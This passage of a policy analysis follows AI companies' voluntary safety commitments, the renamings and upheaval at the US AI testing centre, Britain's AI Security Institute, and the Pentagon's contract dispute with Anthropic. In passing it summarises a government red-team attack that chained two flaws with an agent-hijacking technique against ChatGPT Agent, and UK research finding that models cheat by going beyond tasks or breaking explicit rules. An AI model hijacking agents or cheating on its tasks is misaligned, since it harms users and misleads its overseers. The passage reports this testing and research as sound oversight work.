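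Scores averaged 53% overall, ranging from 83.3% for OpenAI to 13.3% for Apple, which had joined only five months before the cut-off. Anthropic came second with 80.0%, followed by Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Amazon and Meta both scored 66.7%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed that September averaged 44.6%. The researchers suspect that the July group's ordinary business was already closer to what the promises described. If so, a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the promises changed anything.

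The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme to detect insider threats. The average score for this promise is 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its results section. The higher figure is impossible. No company met all three indicators, so even if the five companies that scored above zero had each met two, the average would have been about 21%. Some of the zeros are also unfair, because a few signatories largely do not develop models, and a careful company may not want to publish its security arrangements.

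Rewards for outsiders who report flaws came next, with an average of 34.4%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because of their agreements with the testing centre. The scores can also be too high, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its work with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

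One round of scoring from the end of 2024 cannot show whether companies acted differently after Biden's order was revoked. A second round, using evidence from 2025 and 2026, could measure a change, but only in what companies disclose.

### The missing list on Anthropic's website

In early March 2025, the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed the 2023 promises from its transparency hub, where it tracks its voluntary commitments. The deleted text included promises to share information about managing risks and to research bias and discrimination. A separate set of Biden-era promises, on nonconsensual AI-generated sexual images, stayed up. Anthropic gave no notice of the change, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. The deletion came six weeks after the revocation and looked like a concession to the new government, especially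 because some of the deleted text concerned discrimination.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the substance had not changed, that the company still followed the commitments, and that it was working on a fix. Anthropic then told the news site TechCrunch it would add a section showing where its work matched the commitments.

Archived versions of the hub largely support what Clark said. Anthropic's page of 19 November 2024 listed eight sets of commitments, with the White House promises fourth, and the page of 28 August 2025 listed the same eight in the same order. The list was therefore missing for six months at most. Both versions also mention research on discriminatory outputs from models, as does Anthropic's update of July 2026. Anthropic wrote all three pages, so they cannot prove that the research continued at the same level, but a company that wanted to distance itself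 from the subject would probably have dropped the mention. The promised fix seems to have been only partial, because in August 2025 the notes linking specific work to specific pledges still cited agreements from the G7 and the Seoul summit, and the White House promises appeared only in the closing list.

Anthropic opened the hub two to three weeks after the election, which also counts against the idea that it wanted to hide its promises once Trump had won. Swift (2024) reported in *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* that the hub then contained 72 promises, and that Anthropic's policy chief hoped it might lead to common industry standards.

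### What the companies asked for

Sam Altman's stated views on regulation changed far more than the companies' commitments did. On 16 May 2023 he proposed to the Senate a federal agency that would license models above a certain level of ability and could revoke those licences, along with safety standards and independent audits. On 8 May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead, and asked for light federal rules. The audience may explain part of the difference. A Democrat who wanted to regulate AI chaired the first hearing, and the Republican Ted Cruz chaired the second, which he had called to discuss how America could win the AI race.

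The companies' written advice for the action plan, from March 2025, was less uniform. OpenAI proposed that developers cooperate voluntarily with the government in return for relief from state AI laws, a form of preemption (federal law overriding state law). Google also wanted federal policy to override state rules on frontier models. Anthropic urged the government to strengthen its ability to test models for national security risks and to keep the testing centre. VT News' *Anthropic Removes Biden-Era AI Safety Commitments Amid Policy Shift* summarises Anthropic's advice as a call for more government oversight and tighter limits on chip exports. None of the three companies asked for licences.

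The timing suggests that OpenAI followed the new government, but some of its positions predate Trump's victory. In 2022 it argued to European officials that general-purpose models like its own should not automatically count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. In August 2024, while Biden was president, it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on frontier developers, and argued that such rules should be federal. Google was also consistent, having advised against a single new AI regulator in 2023. Altman's licensing proposal is the exception. OpenAI risked little by making it, because Congress was not close to passing it and Altman never had to decide whether to support a bill with real penalties.

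The effects of competition and politics are hard to separate here because both changed on 20 January 2025. That day Donald Trump took office, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best at a much lower price. OpenAI cited DeepSeek in its March submission as a sign that America's lead was narrow. But competition alone does not explain the submissions, because Anthropic faced the same Chinese rival and the same president, and used the threat from China to argue for export controls and government testing.

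Anthropic did adapt to the new government on political bias. In October 2025, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks accused the company of building "woke AI" and of seeking regulation for its own benefit. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered with a long statement promising that its models were not politically biased, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. By July 2026, the transparency hub listed political even-handedness among the company's research subjects, which it had not done in August 2025. But in the same statement, Amodei also defended Anthropic's support for SB 53, the kind of law the White House wanted to stop.

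The most plausible explanation for OpenAI is that it had long disliked specific binding rules and found this much easier to say once the White House agreed. The election probably changed what Altman was willing to say in public more than what his company wanted. Anthropic's record is harder to explain as following the president, because the company kept asking for oversight that the administration had not offered.

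## The US government's AI testing centre under two presidents

The US testing centre has survived under Trump, as Anthropic urged in March 2025. But it has had three names and at least four heads since 2023. It cannot compel companies to hand over models, so its history also indicates how far developers cooperate voluntarily.

### The founding and the first agreements

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same week Biden signed his AI order. The institute's original tasks were to help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to give researchers environments for studying new risks (U.S. Department of Commerce, *At the Direction of President Biden*, 2023). In May 2024 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, broadened its goals to include advancing the science of AI safety, spreading good practice and supporting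 organisations working in the field (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*). She also announced a network with similar bodies in Britain, Japan, Canada, Singapore and the European Union.

In August 2024 the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which covered models before and after their release. The institute would also work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing* says this work builds on Biden's order and the 2023 promises, though the agreements outlasted the order.

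### What a joint test involves

In one example of the early work, the American and British institutes had access to OpenAI's o1 model for a limited period to test it before its release on 5 December 2024. They gave OpenAI their findings before the release and published a summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, on 18 December.

They tested three kinds of ability: hacking, biology, and software and AI development. Some tests were questions with known answers. In others, the model worked as an agent with software tools until it finished a task or ran out of steps, sometimes while a scientist watched. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency helped the Americans with the hacking tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

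The testers compared o1 with four models that were already available. In the American tests, o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, while the best of the other models solved 35%. On tasks that involved improving other AI models, o1 scored 48% and the best of the others scored 49%. This comparison shows whether a new model is much more dangerous than those people can already use, but not whether it is safe. The version of o1 they tested had trouble using tools, and the testers warned that a better-tuned version might score higher.

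Testing continued under Trump and in one respect went further. In July 2025, the centre's staff tried to break into ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on websites for its users. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that the staff found two previously unknown flaws, which at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

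Anthropic gave government testers early versions of the filters meant to stop people from misusing its models. One of the testers' findings led the company to restructure its safeguards rather than fix a single flaw, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Both companies wrote these accounts partly to promote the collaboration, and Anthropic's mostly does not separate the American work from the British. But a company gains little by inventing serious flaws in its own product, and both describe changes they made because of the tests.

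### A new name and a narrower mission

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025, a month before the ChatGPT Agent test. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security. This criticism was odd, because the institute worked through voluntary agreements, and it is less informative than his list of new tasks.

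| | Under Biden | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Advance the science of AI safety | Evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping AI secure |
| Dangerous abilities | Hacking, biology, and software and AI development in the o1 test | "Demonstrable risks", such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons |
| Foreign models | Not among the founding tasks | Compare them with American ones; look for backdoors and foreign influence |
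| Other governments | A cooperative network of safety institutes | Resist "burdensome" foreign regulation; secure American dominance of standards |
| Outside partners | Companies, universities and civil society | Chiefly companies and other federal agencies |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Not mentioned |
| Access to companies' models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |

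Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, saw a move away from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and global competitiveness. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie) instead welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". MacKenzie is closer to the truth about the tests, since a company whose model the centre had examined for hacking or biological weapons risks in 2024 could expect much the same in 2025. But civil rights groups had lost their stated place in the work, which supports Carvao's view of the centre's wider purposes.

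Some of this narrowing began before Trump's appointees took over. When NIST was setting up the institute in November 2023, it proposed a working group on society and technology, which later became a group on safety and security. Oduro (2025) recalls in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* asking at the time, without success, for civil society's concerns to be part of every group's work.

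The new list omits skill at AI research, although the testers had measured it in o1. This omission matters more for frontier models because, if models can do most of the work of improving AI, development could become too fast for people to supervise. The words "such as" leave room for tests of this skill, but the word "demonstrable" favours dangers that someone has already shown over those that may come with the next model.

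The centre did carry out the new work on foreign models. By July 2026 it had published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, though NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the centre had revealed little about its methods.

The centre also had agreements with more American companies under Trump than under Biden. On 5 May 2026, NIST announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI had never publicly joined the 2023 promises. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part through a task force that the centre convenes.

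### The upheaval of 2026

The centre's most serious difficulties began in April 2026, fifteen months into Trump's term. Kelly had left in February 2025, according to Evotek's *Trump Admin Rebrands AI Safety Institute, Drops 'Safety' Focus*. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April 2026 and was gone after four days. His departure is well established, but the reason given for it comes from anonymous accounts. According to MeriTalk's summary of a Washington Post report, he had to leave once the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon.

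Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced him within about a week. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported Fall's unexplained resignation on 21 July, a day after it became public. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head, and the centre still had no permanent head in November.

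The halt in publishing came while Fall was in charge. Unnamed people quoted in the Wall Street Journal article *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (Hindustan Times) said that in June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out Trump's new executive order on AI. The same people said the centre was still testing models internally, and that the White House had told it to remove the May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. A White House spokeswoman said on the record that Cairncross was doing excellent work and that the administration was working closely together, but did not confirm or deny the instruction.

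The evidence that the reports stopped is stronger than the evidence about who ordered the halt. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, which found in November that the centre was still not publishing.

The halt has two plausible explanations. The first is a struggle over who controls testing. Some officials told the Journal that the June order assigned a new group work that the centre was already doing, and a national security memo from the same week omitted the centre from its section on AI threats. In July the White House also left the centre out of Gold Eagle, a programme for reporting software flaws, although NDTV notes that the Commerce Department took part. The second is that the models had become more dangerous. The Hindustan Times article links the tighter control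 to models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which can carry out cyberattacks, and detailed test results might help an attacker choose a model.

That second explanation justifies withholding some details, but hardly a complete halt to publication. The o1 summary gave scores and general methods, which would have been little use to a hacker. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that Britain's institute published results for two of OpenAI's most capable models as recently as December 2026. Both explanations could be true, since officials who wanted more control could point to a real danger.

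Developers can still learn from a test whose results stay private, because the centre can send them its findings, but customers, rival companies and legislators don't see the results. A company therefore gets less public credit for doing well and risks less harm to its reputation for doing badly. In the earlier inequality, the halt preserves the technical help that lowers *c* but reduces the reputational part of *b*.

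The second renaming reveals less about the centre than the first. In September 2026 Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) treats the order as an attempt to fix a branding problem. NIST last edited its general page on the technology, *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September. By mid-October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

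The centre's move toward the White House matters more, but the public evidence for it comes from anonymous sources. On 12 October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials of the centre to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier, according to CNA. The invitation would therefore have come at about the time of Burns's removal, well before the halt. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Since two news organisations heard similar things from people in different positions, the White House probably has more control over the centre than the organisation chart shows. How much more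 is unclear, because the centre formally remains part of the Commerce Department.

### Ten million dollars a year

The Associated Press puts the centre's annual allocation at $10 million, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which would make the British figure roughly $80 million. It calls the centre "tiny" and reports departures, but gives no headcount. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, $10 million would cover about 33 specialists, with nothing left for computing. Experts from other agencies also help, as they did in the o1 test. Even so, losing three senior people to the White House would matter more at the centre than at an ordinary federal agency.

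Testing is also getting harder. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that checking only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Testers have to examine every step, so the same budget probably buys fewer thorough tests each year.

### Why OpenAI lobbied for its own examiner

OpenAI responded to the upheaval by asking for a stronger centre. Unnamed people told the Journal that the company had spoken privately to administration officials about preserving the centre's power. In June OpenAI published a policy plan that called for giving the centre more resources and responsibilities, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the centre was capable of sophisticated testing. Lehane (2026) repeated the request on 15 July in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal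 action*. He was asking the administration to strengthen the centre further, and he tactfully described it as "strengthened under President Trump", a month after the reported order to stop publishing.

Companies value the centre partly because it finds problems they have missed. The attack on ChatGPT Agent took people who understood both ordinary hacking and AI, and OpenAI could fix the flaws before criminals used them. Government testers may also know from classified work how hostile states operate, which a private evaluation firm could lack even if it were just as good at programming.

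Lehane's essay also points to a commercial reason. He argued that states should not conduct highly technical reviews, which federal experts with access to classified systems could do better. A company that sells one model across the country would much rather face one examiner than several, and it wants that examiner to be predictable. Lehane politely complained that the government was testing models before it had finished the testing rules. Analysts told the Journal that security officials might slow a release if they judged a model risky. A technically competent centre may ask for difficult tests, but it is less likely to misread the results and delay a harmless model.

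Approval from a government tester can also reassure customers. Schwartz, in *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government*, suggests that OpenAI would not want competitors to get such approval first, and warns that the company's lobbying for favourable rules could defeat the institute's purpose. Trump's adviser David Sacks has instead warned that overzealous testing would slow new products, whoever ran it.

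OpenAI's support is weak evidence that it puts safety first, because a company that cared only about revenue could want the same thing. Handing over early versions of products and letting outsiders attack them is better evidence, since it takes engineers' time and can reveal embarrassing flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic did this under both presidents.

The companies also have alternatives if the centre declines. Altman and Amodei have both promoted independent evaluation firms, but the Associated Press points out that the companies can limit those firms' access or stop using them. Companies can also limit the access of a government tester that depends on voluntary agreements, but shutting it out quietly would be harder because they would have to explain themselves to the government.

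### Closer to the president

Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center argues that officials are treating model safety as a national security matter, which favours secrecy and pushes privacy, consumer protection and civil rights aside.

The case for the move is that an office near the president gets more attention and perhaps more money. An unnamed White House official also told The Information that problems in coordinating with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. This argument has some force, because over the summer, while the centre was in the Commerce Department and at a distance from the White House, officials left it out of a security memo and a major cybersecurity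 programme, and its formal independence did not protect its right to publish. But its leaders would now report to, among others, the two men Lutnick reportedly invited to help manage it in the spring, one of whom is said to have ordered the halt. By November, the closer relationship had not led to a permanent director or a published report.

So far the critics have described a risk of interference rather than a known case. If someone did change a finding, outsiders would be unlikely to notice while the reports stay private. The pressure could also hurt a company rather than help it. If officials did remove Burns because he had worked at Anthropic, his successors might hesitate to give an Anthropic model a good result, even when it deserved one. Companies that share unreleased models need to trust the testers to judge them on the evidence, so suspicion of bias alone could make them less open.

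Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, wants to make the centre a permanent unit of NIST by law, which would make it harder for a president to move or close. Others in Congress would give it far more power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would let the centre limit how fast companies increase their models' abilities. A politically influenced test can already mislead the government and annoy a company, but under that bill it could also slow one developer while its rivals moved ahead.

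## Britain's AI institute after a change of government

Britain's AI Security Institute tests many of the same models as the US centre, and three successive prime ministers have kept it testing. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it in 2023, Labour took over under Keir Starmer in July 2024, and Andy Burnham, also of Labour, replaced Starmer in July 2026. The most serious threat to its work came from Washington in September 2026.

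### What the Conservatives left behind

Sunak's government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. That month it also set up the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, which GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* describes as the world's first with public backing. At Bletchley, four large developers agreed to let their models be tested before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Cooperation was therefore patchy before the election. It seems to have improved afterwards, since the institute helped to test OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024.

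Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, where sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the online reference Longterm Wiki, they promised to publish safety frameworks, to assess the risks of their models before and during deployment, and to define the point at which a risk would become "intolerable". They also promised not to develop or deploy a model that went past that point. The 2023 White House promises included testing and reporting, but no commitment to stop. The weakness of the Seoul text is that each company sets its own thresholds. Twenty-seven countries agreed to work on shared ones, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

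The Conservatives did not turn any of this into law. Computer Weekly asked the science department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Companies continued to join the Seoul commitments under Labour. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an update on 7 February 2025, eighteen days after Trump's inauguration, that added more organisations.

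### Paris and a new name

Labour kept the institute's name for its first seven months in office. Then two decisions in one week made British policy look much more like Trump's. At a summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, Britain and the United States both declined to sign a declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI. The British government objected that the text lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*. On 14 February Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute.

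The institute's remit no longer included bias or freedom of speech. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", which was not quite consistent with dropping these two subjects and adding a team on criminal misuse. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained that other programmes in his department dealt with bias. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models, open or closed, wherever they came from. The remit still covered chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the possibility that danger might come from the models themselves rather than from people misusing them. Kyle said the country must not ignore this last risk.

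Some critics expected a bigger change. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* described the government as turning toward defence and national security. The UK institute's later work fits Kyle's account better. In 2026 it published research on models that cheat by going beyond the task or breaking its explicit rules, and found that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect (Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* summarises the findings). A body concerned only with crime and defence would have had less reason to do this research on misaligned AI.

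The timing of the two decisions suggests that the American election influenced them. By the day of the renaming, Labour had governed for seven months and Trump for less than four weeks, and Vice President Vance had criticised AI safety rules in Paris only three days earlier. But the United States did not remove "safety" from its own centre's name until June, so Kyle cannot have been copying that decision. Starmer had set out a plan for economic growth through AI in mid-January, before Trump took office. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus had been on security from the start. The American election probably influenced the wording and timing, but Labour's wish for growth and investment would have pushed it in a similar direction anyway. On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services, which gave ministers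 a reason to stay on good terms with a company whose models their own staff examine.

### The bill that never came

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The party won a large enough majority to pass such a law without opposition votes. More than two years later, it had not introduced a bill to do so, though Parliament was considering other bills that touched on frontier AI.

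| Proposal | Who is behind it | What it would mean for frontier developers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law in Labour's manifesto | The government | Binding rules for makers of the most powerful models | Never introduced |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | The government | Mainly protects essential services, but a new clause would let ministers inspect AI companies | In the House of Lords in October |
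| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Alex Sobel, a Labour MP | A ban on AI that could override human authorities and seriously damage national security | No government backing |

The cyber bill comes closest to fulfilling the promise. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the government was considering how to use the bill to address the risk of losing control of AI, for example by having near misses reported. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Within days the government tabled the new clause. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere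 in the world and test their platforms.

Ministers' other statements make it hard to tell whether they would use such a power. In November the government declined to commit to a dedicated AI bill (Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*). On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued against forcing companies to accept independent tests, because Britain might then lose access to the most advanced models (Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). The two positions are compatible if ministers want a reserve power that they hope never to use, but a company could reasonably conclude that the threat is weak.

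Reynolds's argument explains the delay in 2026 better than the delay in 2024. Labour had more than six months in office before Trump returned, and Biden was unlikely to punish Britain for regulating AI. But six months is a short time to write a law on a new technology, and Starmer put growth first and expected AI to provide some of it. When Parliament debated AI at length, on a data bill, most of the argument was about copyright, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

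### A new prime minister

Within days of taking office, Burnham abolished the science and technology department and the post of technology secretary, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Narayan, the junior AI minister under Starmer, stayed in charge of AI and gained the right to attend cabinet.

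The institute thus moved closer to the prime minister, as the American centre later moved closer to the president. The objections in Britain were mostly practical. Ball (2026) reported in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that responsibility for AI now lay with several departments, and that it was unclear how much of it Narayan would oversee. One consultant who worked with the government had given up on getting anything done before September or October. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported Hogarth's warning that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random.

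Burnham's own priorities then changed. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* cites the Financial Times's judgement that AI had been "largely peripheral" for him in July. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that the technology was at a tipping point, and that controlling it would be the main aim of Britain's year leading the G20 group of the largest economies. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists what he wanted countries to agree on, including human control over AI, prompt reporting of incidents and checks on developers by independent experts.

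Burnham was prime minister in both July and November, so his arrival cannot explain the shift. Between those months, hackers used AI in an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and the institute warned him in a letter that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. The institute seems to have influenced the prime minister, whereas the American case concerned a leader's effect on a testing body. The effect on developers is less clear, because Burnham asked them to be transparent and offered them the institute's help but required nothing of them.

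### Washington's say over British tests

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain until American authorities had judged them secure. Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model. The institute said in a letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express) points out that ministers never confirmed that the problem went beyond this model.

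The US administration reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Narayan told Parliament that Britain had kept its pre-release access to the most powerful models after talks with the companies and the US government (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He said the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

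That evaluation is good evidence that Google still cooperated, but the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. In December, the institute published results for two of OpenAI's most capable models. These are some evidence that OpenAI cooperated too, although they don't establish whether the testers had access to both models before the public did. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

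Anthropic's behaviour in September is one of the clearer signs that a government can change a company's safety work without passing a law. Its chief executive had not changed, and a year earlier it had publicly praised its work with British testers. The company reportedly gave the institute no explanation for keeping Mythos 5.1 in the United States, so it may have had its own security reasons. A change of president does not explain the episode, because Trump was in office when Anthropic shared its models with Britain, when it stopped, and when Washington dropped its objection.

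### What protected the institute

Money and staff helped. The institute has roughly eight times the budget of the American centre and, by Narayan's count, more than 100 technical specialists, so a few resignations would not stop its work. Its leadership has also been steadier. Hogarth has chaired it under both Starmer and Burnham, while the American centre went through several directors. British civil servants normally keep their jobs when ministers change. A new minister can redirect them, as Kyle did, but would struggle to replace them with political allies.

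The institute's legal position is weak. The government declined in November 2026 to put it on a statutory basis, so a prime minister could close it about as easily as Burnham closed the department it belonged to. The cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stresses in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models or any action when the institute's assessment differs from a company's.

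Agreement between the parties probably did the most to protect the institute. The Conservatives founded it and Labour kept it. The committee that wanted its access and talent "protected and strengthened" had Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members. Robert Jenrick of Reform UK, a party to the right of the Conservatives, has said his party is "very worried" about AI (LBC's *UK 'cannot put the brakes on AI' using domestic legislation*). The institute also gives Britain influence over a technology mostly developed abroad, which is useful to any government.

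The agreement between Labour and the Conservatives limits what Britain's experience can show about the United States. Trump had campaigned against his predecessor's AI policy, whereas Labour came to power promising to go further than the Conservatives. No British leader has yet tried to weaken the institute, so its survival is not evidence that it could withstand such an attempt.

Britain also has less power over the companies. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the other leading developers are American or Chinese and could keep their models out of the country. A British law can therefore never cost a company more than its British business is worth, so *L* in the earlier inequality cannot exceed that value. With *c* = 30 and *b* = 10, *pL* has to exceed 20 for a testing programme to survive. Since *p* cannot be greater than 1, the threat of a British law could save the programme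 only if the company's British business were worth more than 20. Reynolds's fear of losing access reflects the same problem for the government. The institute can still make testing more worthwhile for companies, but only while they and the US government allow it access to the models.

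## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used its position as a customer to press Anthropic to drop two limits on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and the government's response went much further than switching to another supplier.

### Two limits in a $200 million contract

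Both sides accept most of the facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* that Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its ordinary ones, and by January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI controls weapons without adequate human oversight.

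In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all suppliers by ordering an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services.

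The limits on military use existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, so it might never have found out if the department had broken the terms. It also could not alter or switch off a model after delivering it.

### Who decides what the military may do

The government's main argument is that a supplier that forbids something the law allows is making military policy without answering to the public. Voters elect the president and Congress, who answer for how the country fights, but they don't elect the chief executive of a software company. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department's other suppliers would never hold "veto power" over the department. The Pentagon also considered the limits unnecessary because military policy and the law already covered both subjects, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for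 relief from defence department's advance*.

Commanders also need to know in advance that a tool will work. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. A commander under missile attack could hardly wait for an answer. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a Trump-aligned think tank, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when a supplier that the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

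Anthropic's two limits rested on different arguments. On weapons, Amodei (2026) argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that today's models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person involved. He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said the company had offered to help make the systems more reliable. On surveillance, he argued that the law was out of date. Government agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of each person's life across the whole population.

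The democratic argument is strong on who should decide, but it doesn't oblige a company to sell. Both sides agreed that the department could choose another supplier, and Amodei offered to help it switch. The argument is stronger when switching is slow, as it turned out to be. The appeal to existing rules is weaker, because the main rule on autonomous weapons is a department directive that a defence secretary can rewrite. A promise to obey it would have constrained Hegseth only until he changed it. Congress could settle both questions by law, which would answer the government's objection better than a contract with one company.

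### From the deadline to the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the whole government, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February and pointed out that the two threats were contradictory, since they treated Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

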